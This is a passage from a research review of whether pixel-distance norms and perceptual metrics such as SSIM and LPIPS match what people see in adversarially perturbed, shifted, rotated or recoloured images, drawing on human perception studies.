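DSSIM, or structural dissimilarity, rises as SSIM falls. These percentages are not detection rates, because some of the faces were unaltered. Group answers also overstate what individuals can see. If eleven workers each chose between two options and were independently right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 75% of the time.

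Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that L2 and DSSIM measure visibility poorly because neither is linearly related to it, but a good measure need not be, since the psychometric function that relates accuracy to the size of a change is a curve. The order of the four attacks by L2 matches their order by visibility fairly well, with only NES and Bandits swapped, for a rank correlation of 0.8. Square was the most conspicuous attack. It also had by far the largest L2, because it uses its full budget on every image while the others stop once they succeed.

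Comparisons across budgets give better evidence against both L2 and DSSIM. NES at a budget of 50 had an average L2 of 9.1, and the groups were right 82% of the time. Square at a budget of 14 had a larger L2, 10.0, but the groups were right only 60% of the time. DSSIM orders this pair correctly, at 0.062 for NES and 0.047 for Square. But when Square's budget rises to 16, its DSSIM of 0.052 is still lower than that of NES, even though the groups were right 95% of the time. Each percentage comes from 100 images and has a standard error of up to five points, so differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

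The attacks were more noticeable on brightly lit faces with large areas of skin. This fits the earlier evidence on masking, since smooth skin has little texture to hide noise.

### L1 compared with viewers' choices

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, compared L1 with human rankings rather than with thresholds. They showed 20 students and researchers an original image with up to 20 altered versions and asked them to choose the five closest to the original. The ten originals came from CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs.

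To compare these choices, they wrote each person's selection as a list with 1 for each chosen image and 0 for the others. They then averaged the lists for all 20 people and calculated

difference = ½ Σ |selectionᵢ − averageᵢ|

where i runs over the altered images. The difference is 0 if everyone chooses the same five. In general, it is 5 minus the number of choices that the selection shares, on average, with one of the participants.

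Individual participants' choices differed from the average by 0.73, while the five images with the smallest L1 distances differed from it by 1.18. A participant therefore had about 4.3 of five choices in common with a typical viewer, compared with about 3.8 for the L1 selection. If all 20 versions were on display, five random choices would have only 1.25 in common with a typical viewer's, on average.

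Salamati and colleagues emphasise that L1 differs from human judgment, but on these images L1 came close to it. The altered versions came from the same search, which a human had guided by choosing the closest ones in earlier rounds, and L1 should do best when the alterations are alike. The comparison also uses only ten originals, and the paper gives no margin of error for the gap between 0.73 and 1.18.

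### Larger changes of the same kind

Among perturbations of the same kind, those with a larger norm are usually more visible to people. In the face study by Xu and colleagues, which collected 780 answers at each of three budgets, the share of correct answers rose with the budget, from 35% at 4/255 to 88.3% at 16/255. The doubt about the study's chance level doesn't affect this ordering.

In other studies, people also detected changes more often at larger budgets. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, people were poor at spotting altered birds at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 but spotted most of them at the larger budgets. People detected M-Attack-V2 more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. For the NES attack on faces, correct group answers rose from 47% at a budget of 10 to 82% at 50.

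The rise is not always steady. NES fell from 64% to 60% between budgets of 16 and 20, and Square fell from 71% to 60% between 12 and 14 before rising to 95% at 16. With 100 images per budget, sampling error could explain both dips. SimBA stayed between 55% and 59% at every budget, but its average L2 rose only from 3.5 to 4.8, which may be too small a range to show a trend.

A researcher who uses one attack can therefore measure how visible its changes are at a few budgets and choose the budget that suits the purpose. The result may not apply to another attack, or even to a different area of the same picture, as the panda's large box and whole-picture change show.

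Agreement with people's judgments within one kind of change also gives no reason to prefer one norm to another. Doubling every value in a fixed perturbation, without exceeding the pixel range, doubles its L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, so all three rank the weaker and stronger versions identically. The norms can rank perturbations differently only when the pattern changes, and people's judgments depart from all three norms in those cases.

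## Testing whether a small distance guarantees a similar appearance

A small distance guarantees a similar appearance only if every image within the distance budget looks like the original. One exception refutes the guarantee at that budget, so experimenters can search for exceptions instead of sampling typical attacks. Sharif and colleagues did this for L0, L2 and L-infinity.

### Altered images designed to mislead people

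Sharif and colleagues showed original images and altered versions to separate groups of people and asked them to name what each image showed. They did not ask how similar two images looked, because images can be similar in many ways. If the groups gave different names, the two images must look different, but matching names made it only likely that they looked alike.

Each experiment had three groups. The first saw unaltered images, and the second saw adversarial examples meant to look unchanged. The third saw images at a similar distance from the originals, but designed to mislead people as well as the network. Every participant named 25 images, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The images were thumbnails, so participants saw each one at its original size, doubled and quadrupled. In all, 399 people took part online, 201 of them in the L0 experiment and 99 in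 each of the others. (The abstract that Sharif and colleagues published with the workshop version gives 299.)

The L0 test used 75 handwritten digits from MNIST, each 28 by 28 pixels. The attack from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, limited to changing 15% of the pixels, caused the network to misclassify 68 of them and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the third group, a team member redrew the digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output, trying to change as few pixels as possible. The hand edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784.

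The other two experiments, one for L2 and one for L-infinity, each used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. In the L2 experiment, every altered image was at a distance of exactly 6 from the original. The search for the second group's images started from a version with high SSIM to the original, and the search for the third group's started from one with low SSIM. In the L-infinity experiment, the distance was 0.1, and after each attack step the program raised SSIM for the second group or lowered it for the third.

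| Distance | Originals | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the average shares of images that participants named correctly. Guessing among ten labels would give 10%, so a score of 3% means people saw a different digit in the hand-edited images. These participants were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 against 4.47). In the other two experiments, confidence fell from above 4.3 to about 3. Many of those photographs had probably become hard to recognise without looking convincingly like something else.

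In the L2 experiment, accuracy was 89% for the high-SSIM versions and 57% for the low-SSIM ones at the same L2 distance, which is also evidence that SSIM captures something about appearance that L2 misses. But a high SSIM doesn't guarantee a similar appearance either. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, and the altered picture had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original. A noisy copy of the original, which still showed the right person, scored 0.87.

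### What the counterexamples prove

These results count against every version of the guarantee at the budgets tested, because some images within those budgets violate it. The results don't prove that ordinary attacks produce such images, and Sharif and colleagues warn against concluding that the adversarial examples in earlier papers are perceptible.

The second group's results partly support that warning. People named the adversarial examples about as well as the originals under L0 and L2, but their accuracy fell from 91% to 79% under L-infinity, even though the program had been raising SSIM to keep the images presentable. An attack that didn't raise SSIM would probably have lowered accuracy further.

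Sharif and colleagues conclude from the 89% that 6 is a reasonable bound for L2 attacks. At most, the result supports that bound for keeping the object's category recognisable, since participants may have seen the changes clearly and still recognised the object. Only 25 people were in the group that saw the originals, so a non-significant difference of four points is weak evidence that there was no difference.

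People's accuracy can fall below 57% on images within an L2 distance of 6. If no value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by more than 0.1, the L2 distance from the original is at most 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. All the images from the L-infinity experiment are therefore within the L2 limit too, including those that people named correctly only 36% of the time.

### Whether the budgets were too large

An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the common budget of 8/255. An L2 distance of 6 is also large, equivalent to a root mean squared change of about 28/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74. Changes this large can easily degrade a thumbnail, so the L2 and L-infinity results may not apply to smaller budgets. This concern applies less to the L0 result, because the hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels than the published attack did.

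Sharif and colleagues reply that lower thresholds might guarantee similarity but might also exclude the successful attacks. Whether they do depends on the network, and for ordinary networks a much lower threshold would still allow many successful attacks. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, a budget of 1/255 was enough to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy on bird photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%, and people were poor at spotting changes of that size.

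The reply works better for robust networks, which are trained on altered images so that they resist small perturbations. One such network in the same paper correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 80.1% under attack at 1/255 and 45.5% at 8/255. Most attacks on it need a larger budget to succeed. Sharif and colleagues also attacked robust networks, which helps explain why they needed large distances.

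*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* repeats the search for misleading images on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program searched the dataset for the image of a different digit that matched it most closely after small shifts and rotations, then altered the original to resemble that image. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

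| Attack | Digits that changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0 | 55% |
| L-infinity of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

These budgets are far larger than 8/255, but researchers had already built digit classifiers to withstand changes of up to 0.4. In the last two rows, the program found misleading versions of 37 digits, while people working by hand found them for 88 within the same budget. An automatic search that finds few misleading images is therefore poor evidence that a budget is safe.

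The same paper proves that building a distance that fully agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. Such a distance would place every image with the same label as the original closer to it than any image with a different label, so a program could label any picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. The proof does not settle whether a small enough Lp budget preserves the label, which is a much weaker requirement.

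Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) answer the objection most directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Their robust network misclassified 2,629 of the altered images. Three members of the team then labeled those 2,629 images, followed by the unaltered versions. They labeled about 64% of the altered images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals.

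Bartoldson and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the altered images. They kept an image's label if at least two of the four raters chose it or one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or about 7% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Nobody had designed the attacks to mislead people, so ordinary attacks on a robust network at this budget seem to produce some images like those Sharif and colleagues had to construct.

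The 7% figure is rough. Three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample, and they saw the altered version of each image first, which may have made the original easier to name. The rule also doesn't require the original to be recognisable to people, and some CIFAR-10 thumbnails are unclear before anyone alters them.

A perturbation budget can preserve an image's category and still allow visible changes. The bird study described earlier shows that a budget of 8/255 does not guarantee that changes are invisible, at least to people looking for them.

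### Brief views of larger photographs

Thumbnails have few pixels per object, so it may be easier for an attack to change what they show. Elsayed and colleagues tested photographs that covered about 14 degrees of the viewer's visual field. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that cut short its processing, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers wanted perturbations that might also work on people, so they designed them to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of peripheral vision.

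The main comparison was between a perturbation and the same perturbation turned upside down, since flipping it does not change any Lp distance from the original photograph. Elsayed and colleagues compressed the range of the photographs' pixel values so that neither version would be clipped. At an L-infinity distance of 32/255, people made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same data, puts the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points. The increase did not appear in every participant; with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 were less accurate on the upright version.

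In a second test, at a distance of 40/255, neither of the two answers offered was correct. For example, participants sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane that the attack had altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. Participants chose the category the attack targeted more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures unclear.

Elsayed and colleagues chose these distances to be noticeable, so their experiment does not show that an invisible change can mislead people. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit. People made mistakes on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of those with the perturbation upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the effect may arise because the upright perturbation covers parts of the picture that people need to tell cats from dogs.

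### Slight preferences in unhurried choices

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and removed the time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- In the first, the photograph showed a cat, and the attack made one version more cat-like to the networks and the other less.
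- In the second, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation toward "cat", and the other had the same perturbation reversed from left to right.
- In the third, the photograph again showed something else, and the two versions had perturbations toward different categories, such as cat and truck.

In all three experiments, people favoured the version that the networks favoured, by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in the first and 5 to 7 in the others. The preference grew with the budget but was present even at 2/255. At that budget in the third experiment, people agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used.

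The results of the first two experiments have other possible explanations. In the first, an attack could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people may have chosen the attacked pictures because they looked more distorted than those with reversed perturbations, although a control test suggested otherwise. The third experiment avoids both problems because people's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question, but the questions were odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

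After correction for guessing, a score of 52% means that the perturbation determined the answer on only about 4% of trials. An effect this small is detectable because each experiment collected about 37,000 answers. The result shows that the two versions affect viewers slightly differently, but not that anyone could point to a difference between them.

A score near 50% also doesn't show that the changes are invisible. Someone may clearly see that two pictures of an omelette differ and still find neither of them cat-like. To find out what people can see, an experimenter has to ask them which picture is altered.

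Participants made few mistakes when naming single altered pictures, even with perturbations of 16/255. The perturbations could thus influence a choice between two nearly identical pictures without changing what people thought the pictures showed.

A further experiment compared two attacks, both with a budget of 16/255. One used convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, and the other used self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly. People more often chose the self-attention version when asked which looked more like the attack's category. Its perturbations contained more distinct edges, and larger differences in edges were weakly associated with stronger preferences (a rank correlation of 0.16).

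### Category changes designed with robust networks

Larger photographs can also change category at fairly small distances. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* shows a pineapple replacing a goldfinch at an L2 distance of 19, and a strawberry replacing a hermit crab at 22. Random noise of the same size leaves both animals recognisable. The new objects came from deliberate editing, but an attack can find such changes automatically if it uses the right network.

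In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people photographs of 224 by 224 pixels for 200 milliseconds each. Participants then chose from nine animal categories, without seeing the original. The largest of the main limits on the alterations was an L2 distance of 30, which is a root mean squared change of about 20/255. For comparison, two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart.

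At a distance of 30, the effect on people's answers depended almost entirely on how the perturbation was made. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random perturbations of up to this size do not change people's answers. Perturbations designed with an ordinary network also had almost no effect. But when the attack used a network trained to resist L2 changes of up to 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending in a real photograph from that category, up to the same distance, had hardly any effect.

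This effect was about the same at viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so, unlike the effect Elsayed and colleagues found, it does not seem to depend on a very brief view. But 800 milliseconds is still short, and the experiment did not include unlimited viewing.

These budgets are also larger than 8/255, which limits the L2 distance to about 12.2 in a photograph of this size. The targeted attacks were much less effective at smaller distances. At an L2 distance of 9, about 10% of answers named the attack's category. Gaziv and colleagues thought perturbations with an L-infinity limit looked about as effective as those with an L2 limit, but they judged this by eye. The evidence that 8/255 fails to preserve the category is therefore stronger for CIFAR-10 thumbnails than for larger photographs.

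The list of answers can also affect such results. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that much of the agreement earlier studies had reported between people and networks on adversarial images came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. The list of answers is unlikely to explain the 60% in Gaziv and colleagues' targeted test, because people had the same nine options whichever category the attack aimed at. The 90% is easier to question, because people who could no longer make out any animal still had to pick one. That figure therefore includes unrecognisable pictures as well as those that convincingly looked like a different animal.

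*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses robust networks and much fainter changes to study brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Most of its analyses use a budget of 5. In a pilot experiment, noise of this size fell below the detection threshold. This result supports the budget only for the kind of noise tested, because a different pattern of the same size can affect people differently, as the upside-down perturbations show.

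Robust networks are also imperfect guides to what people see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks strongly disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made so that it would disagree with another network, no better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choices 85% to 87% of the time. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

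These pictures were not small changes to an original, so they don't test any budget directly. But if robust networks' category boundaries differ from people's, an attack that relies on such a network can miss nearby images that people would see as something else. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as lower bounds.

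## Testing large pixel changes that people miss: shifts, rotations and lighting

If people can't see a change with a large Lp distance, then two images don't need a small Lp distance to look alike. Small movements of the whole picture are good candidates for such changes, because they can alter almost every pixel value while leaving the objects in it unchanged.

### Why a small movement is a large pixel change

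In a 256 by 256 greyscale picture with values from 0 to 255, the right half might be 200 levels brighter than the left. Moving the picture one pixel to the right then changes every pixel in the column beside the edge by 200. The L-infinity distance is therefore 200, and the L2 distance is 200 × √256, or 3,200. For comparison, an L-infinity budget of 8 allows an L2 distance of at most 2,048 in a picture of this size, reached when all 65,536 pixels change by 8.

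Most photographs have detail everywhere, and Fourier analysis gives the total effect. A shift leaves the strength of every grating in the image unchanged and only moves its stripes. If the picture moves sideways by d pixels, then, apart from effects at the borders,

‖δ‖₂² = Σ 4 sin²(πfd) |X(f)|²

where |X(f)| is the strength of a grating in the original and f is its horizontal frequency in cycles per pixel. For a shift of one pixel, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels contribute a difference 1.41 times their own strength, while stripes that repeat every 100 pixels contribute only 0.06 times theirs. Stripes that repeat every 2 pixels swap light and dark completely. Photographs with strong fine detail therefore have the largest L2 distances from their shifted copies, although a viewer sees the same detail in both.

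### Rotated and shifted thumbnails

Engstrom and colleagues searched for rotations and small shifts that would make a classifier mislabel an image. In two of their examples, both thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, the network took a transformed dog for a cat and a transformed horse for a truck. Sharif and colleagues give the distances between these images and their originals:

| Measure | Distance, at least | Largest possible |
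|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,010 | 3,072 |
| L2 | 15.83 | 55.43 |
| L-infinity | 0.87 | 1 |

The transformation changed about 98% of the pixel values. The L2 distance is nine times 1.74, the largest possible within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and corresponds to a root mean squared difference of 0.29. The unrelated photographs that Gaziv and colleagues used for comparison were typically 130 apart in L2, which corresponds to a root mean squared difference of about 0.34. By this measure, the transformed dog is almost as far from its original as an unrelated photograph might be. Some of this distance may come from the corners, which a rotation leaves empty and a program has to fill.

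These numbers do not show that people would miss the changes. Sharif and colleagues call the perceptual differences small, but the participants in their experiments named other images. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees. Anyone who sees a picture of a dog beside a copy turned by 30 degrees will notice the rotation at once, but will still call the animal a dog. The example therefore concerns whether the category changes, not whether the rotation is visible. (Larger rotations can change the category too, since half a turn makes a handwritten 6 into a 9.) Testing whether people miss rotations and shifts requires changes close to the smallest that people can detect.

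### How far a picture can move before people notice

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured these thresholds with natural images and the forced-choice method described earlier. Observers reached 75% correct at a shift of 0.23 degrees of visual angle, a rotation of 3.6 degrees, or an enlargement by a factor of 1.03. The margins are wide for shifts (±0.10 degrees) and rotations (±1.5 degrees). In a later experiment, members of the same group used photographs 454 pixels wide that covered about 7.1 degrees. At that size, a shift of 0.23 degrees is about 15 pixels.

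Older experiments with simple artificial patterns had found nearly the same thresholds for rotation (3 degrees) and scale (a factor of 1.03). Their threshold for shifts was only 0.024 degrees, about a tenth of the new one. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute this difference to conditions close to hyperacuity, in which people judge position with exceptional precision. A more recent experiment with small striped patches found a shift threshold between the two, at 0.12 degrees, and a rotation threshold of 2.7 degrees, slightly lower than the one Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found.

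The tenfold gap limits what we can conclude from the new threshold. A person comparing two photographs in different places has no fixed reference point for judging a small movement. In a flicker test, even a slight shift would make the whole picture jump. So a shift of 0.1 degrees may be invisible in one display and obvious in another, although its Lp distance is the same in both.

### Where the metrics put the same thresholds

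To compare metrics with people, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues estimated how large a shift, rotation or enlargement must be before each metric predicts that it is visible. They used the cut-off distances described earlier, which come from curves fitted to TID2013 ratings. For root mean squared error (RMSE), the cut-off was 0.020, or about 5 levels out of 255. They then shifted, rotated and resized 250 images from each of four collections by increasing amounts, and recorded the amount at which each metric reached its cut-off.

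Shifting or rotating a photograph normally leaves blank borders, which would add to the distance. The researchers therefore surrounded each colour image with mirrored copies of itself, transformed the mosaic and cropped it to the original size. The table gives the metrics' thresholds on the two collections of larger photographs, TID2013 and ImageNet.

| Measure | Shift in degrees, TID2013 | Shift in degrees, ImageNet | Rotation in degrees, TID2013 | Rotation in degrees, ImageNet | Scale, TID2013 | Scale, ImageNet |
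|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.047 | 1.008 |
| SSIM | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1.048 | 1.007 |
| LPIPS | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.057 | 1.009 |
| DISTS | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.062 | 1.008 |
| PIM | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1.059 | 1.009 |
| People | 0.23 | 0.23 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

On ImageNet, RMSE reaches its cut-off at about a sixth of the shift and a nineteenth of the rotation that people need to notice a change. SSIM and LPIPS do little better. DISTS and PIM come closest to people on shifts, as their designs would suggest, since DISTS tolerates rearranged texture and PIM was trained on neighbouring video frames. But their thresholds on ImageNet vary so much (0.13 ± 0.15 for DISTS and 0.15 ± 0.13 for PIM) that this advantage is uncertain. All five metrics reach their cut-offs at less than a tenth of the rotation that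 people need.

All the metrics reach their cut-offs at larger rotations on thumbnails than on larger images. For RMSE, the cut-off is 1.1 degrees on CIFAR-10 and 2 degrees on handwritten digits. A rotation moves each pixel by its distance from the centre times the angle in radians, so 1.1 degrees moves the edge of a 32-pixel thumbnail by 0.3 pixels, and 0.10 degrees moves the edge of a 512-pixel-wide TID2013 photograph by 0.45 pixels. RMSE responds to movements of less than a pixel in both cases. The better match on thumbnails therefore comes mostly from their size, and doesn't show that the metrics are closer to human vision.

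The same geometry casts doubt on some of the scale results. Rotating a picture by a small angle of θ radians moves each pixel as far as enlarging it by a factor of 1 + θ does, but in a different direction, so RMSE should respond about equally to both. On TID2013, RMSE reached its cut-off at a rotation of 0.10 degrees, which corresponds to an enlargement of about 0.2%, but the table gives 4.7%. The mismatch on ImageNet is much smaller (0.3% against 0.8%). The TID2013 scale figures, which make every metric look less sensitive to scale than people are, should therefore be confirmed before anyone relies on them.

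### The conversion to a common scale

The weakest part of this comparison is the curve that converts each metric's distances into ratings. TID2013 contains noise, blur, compression and colour changes, but no distortion that moves the whole picture. The fitted curve for RMSE gives the distance at which people start to notice a typical distortion of those kinds, and Alabau-Bosque and colleagues apply that value to movements. If a metric's curve is wrong near the limit of visibility, every threshold for that metric is wrong too.

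Raising RMSE's cut-off is unlikely to make it match people on shifts, rotations and scale all at once. On ImageNet, the threshold would have to rise more than sixfold for shifts, nineteenfold for rotations and about fourfold for scale. The exact thresholds are therefore less reliable than the finding that RMSE treats movements and other distortions unequally.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also ran a test that does not use the human rating scale. They ranked the changes by the RMSE between the original image and the version in which people could just see the change. On both collections of photographs, people noticed a change of scale at the smallest pixel error, followed by a shift, a rotation, a red-green shift in the lighting, and a yellow-blue shift in the lighting. If L2 tracked visibility, all five errors would be equal.

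No metric reproduced the full order. On ImageNet, SSIM, LPIPS and PIM were most sensitive to the yellow-blue change, which people were least sensitive to. On the two collections of photographs, only PerceptNet, a network built to imitate the early stages of human vision, responded more to all three movements than to both lighting changes.

Comparing whole response curves is another way to rely less on a single cut-off. Dauden Oliver (2025) compares the curves of the same six metrics with human ones for five photographs, looking at their shape, their range and how much they depend on the photograph.

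### Pixel error at the human threshold

A direct test of L2 needs no rated database at all. An experimenter can find the smallest visible rotation and the smallest visible noise for the same photograph, then calculate the pixel error of each. Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024), in *RAID-Database*, collected suitable data. (RAID stands here for Responses to Affine Image Distortions, and has nothing to do with the set of altered images of the same name described earlier. Shifts, rotations and changes of scale are all affine, which means that they keep straight lines straight.)

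The researchers altered 24 photographs in four ways, at nine levels each, to make 864 images. The largest changes were a rotation of 18 degrees, a sideways shift of 0.63 degrees of visual angle, a 9% change of scale, and random noise with a variance of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each photograph had a circular outline with soft edges, so observers could not use the borders as a guide. 105 observers viewed the images from 80 cm away in the laboratory.

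In each trial, observers saw two pairs of images, all four with the same kind of change to the same photograph, and chose the pair with the larger difference. A statistical method then assigns a value ψ to each level of change. It assumes that an observer picks the second pair whenever

|ψ₃ − ψ₄| − |ψ₁ − ψ₂| + noise > 0

and finds the values that best predict the choices. The unit of the scale is the standard deviation of the noise in people's judgments. For one photograph, the values were 0.55 at a rotation of 2 degrees, 1.04 at 4 degrees, 2.56 at 10 degrees and 4.92 at 18 degrees. If a difference of one unit marks the threshold, people would begin to notice the rotation at about 3.8 degrees, close to the 3.6 degrees from the forced-choice experiment.

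*RAID-Database* lists the earlier threshold for scale as "1.026%", but the earlier experiment found a factor of about 1.03, an enlargement of roughly 3%. The percent sign is probably a mistake.

People's responses to rotation, shift and scale rose almost in a straight line, even well above the threshold. Pixel error can't keep rising like this, because once fine details have moved by more than their own width, moving them farther adds little. Responses to noise rose quickly and then levelled off. This is partly because the noise was increased in equal steps of variance. L2 grows with the square root of the variance, so its growth slows too.

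The final release, *RAID-Dataset* (2025), doubled the number of observers to 210 and contains over 40,000 comparisons. In *On the RAID dataset of perceptual responses*, Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2026) used these responses to calculate the mean squared error at each human threshold. The error was significantly lower for noise than for rotation, shift or scale, and the last three did not differ significantly from one another. The result was the same whether they compared each altered image with the original or added up the errors between successive levels.

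People therefore notice noise but miss a movement that produces the same pixel error. An L2 budget large enough to include all barely visible movements would also allow plainly visible noise, at least on typical photographs. Kingdom, Field and Olmos (2007) had similarly found that people viewing natural scenes were relatively insensitive to geometric changes when all changes had the same Euclidean distance.

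Thresholds also varied between photographs. The standard deviation of the mean squared error at threshold was 46% of the average for noise, 55% for scale, 58% for shifts and 62% for rotation. (Under L2, which is proportional to the square root, the spread would be roughly half as large.) Two relationships account for part of the variation:

- People needed more noise before they noticed it in photographs with a larger share of fine detail. The correlation was 0.71, as masking would predict.
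- People noticed rotation at a smaller pixel error in photographs with strong horizontal and vertical structure (a correlation of −0.64). A tilted horizon is easy to see, whereas foliage has no obvious upright position.

Daudén-Oliver and colleagues suggest that people tolerate larger shifts in complex or repetitive scenes. But moving a busy picture by a given amount produces more pixel error than moving a smooth one, which could also explain the data. The mean squared error at threshold would be higher for busy pictures even if people needed the same shift in both. Separating the two explanations would require comparing thresholds in degrees as well. This objection doesn't affect the comparison with noise in the same way, because the gap there is between two kinds of change to the same 24 photographs.

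### Brightness and the colour of the light

A change in lighting also alters nearly every pixel. On the standard sRGB scale, dimming the light by 10% lowers a pixel value of 200 to about 191, a larger change than a budget of 8/255 allows. People recognise the same scene at noon and at dusk, so they may overlook such small changes in lighting.

Yoonessi and Kingdom (2008) explain that expectation. Human vision partly discounts the lighting of a scene in order to see its surfaces. A new light source tends to change brightness and colour uniformly across a picture, so people should be relatively insensitive to uniform changes. If this insensitivity is an adaptation to real scenes, it should be stronger for photographs than for meaningless patterns.

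Yoonessi and Kingdom (2009) found the reverse. People were more sensitive to every kind of colour change in intact photographs than in scrambled versions, in which the component gratings keep their strengths but lose their alignment, so that no objects remain. Control experiments ruled out familiarity with the scenes' colours as the cause and suggested that the scenes' spatial structure was responsible.

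Adding the same amount to every pixel gives the same Lp distance on a photograph as on its scrambled version, yet people notice the change more easily on the photograph. This is another failure of pixel distance, and it is evidence against a general blindness to lighting changes. It does not contradict the order that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found, because people can see a colour change more easily in a real scene than in a scrambled one and still need more pixel error to see it than to see a shift.

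Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured thresholds for changes in the colour of the light in four directions away from white on a standard colour diagram. The thresholds fitted an ellipse that was longer from yellow to blue than from red to green, so people tolerated larger yellow-blue changes. The ellipse had about the same shape as MacAdam's ellipses but was roughly five times as large, which agrees with an earlier study of textured patterns. MacAdam used a matching task, which allows finer distinctions.

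The researchers then tinted images with 20 hues at eight strengths and found the corresponding ellipse for each metric. RMSE did fairly well on the larger photographs. Its ellipse differed from the human one by 0.010 on TID2013 and 0.008 on ImageNet, in the units of the colour diagram, compared with about 0.02 for SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS. PIM was closest, at 0.005 on both. The margins of error are about as large as these differences, so the ranking is tentative, but the results don't suggest that SSIM or LPIPS handles coloured light better than RMSE does.

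There is less evidence on brightness alone. The change in Wang and Bovik's brightened photograph is two and a half times a budget of 8/255, but the photograph only illustrates a change that viewers can see and hardly mind. It does not establish a measured threshold. Colour changes do not always escape notice either, since people readily noticed Fazlija and colleagues' recoloured adversarial images.

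### Warped and cropped photographs

An attacker can also move different parts of a picture by different amounts. The method in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* gives every pixel of the new image a small displacement (Δu, Δv) and copies the value found at that position in the original. If the position falls between pixels, the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest. To keep the warp smooth, it penalises differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

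penalty = Σ √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²)

where p and q are neighbours. Shifting the whole picture costs nothing under this formula, because all neighbours move together, whereas an Lp distance would penalise the shift heavily. In the published examples, the displacements are largest near the outlines of the main object.

In the viewer test described earlier, workers picked the warped version as more realistic 47% of the time. The test used 600 warped photographs, with about five answers for each. The researchers note that warping can produce large Lp distances, but they report the size of their warps as displacement, so we can't tell from the test how large an Lp distance viewers accepted. The workers also judged realism rather than whether they could see a difference.

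Cropping gives a cleaner comparison with ordinary perturbations, though without human answers. In August 2026, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* measured three changes to its test images with LPIPS and SSIM:

| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly lossless JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Adversarial perturbation, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, resized to the original size | 0.074 | 0.696 |

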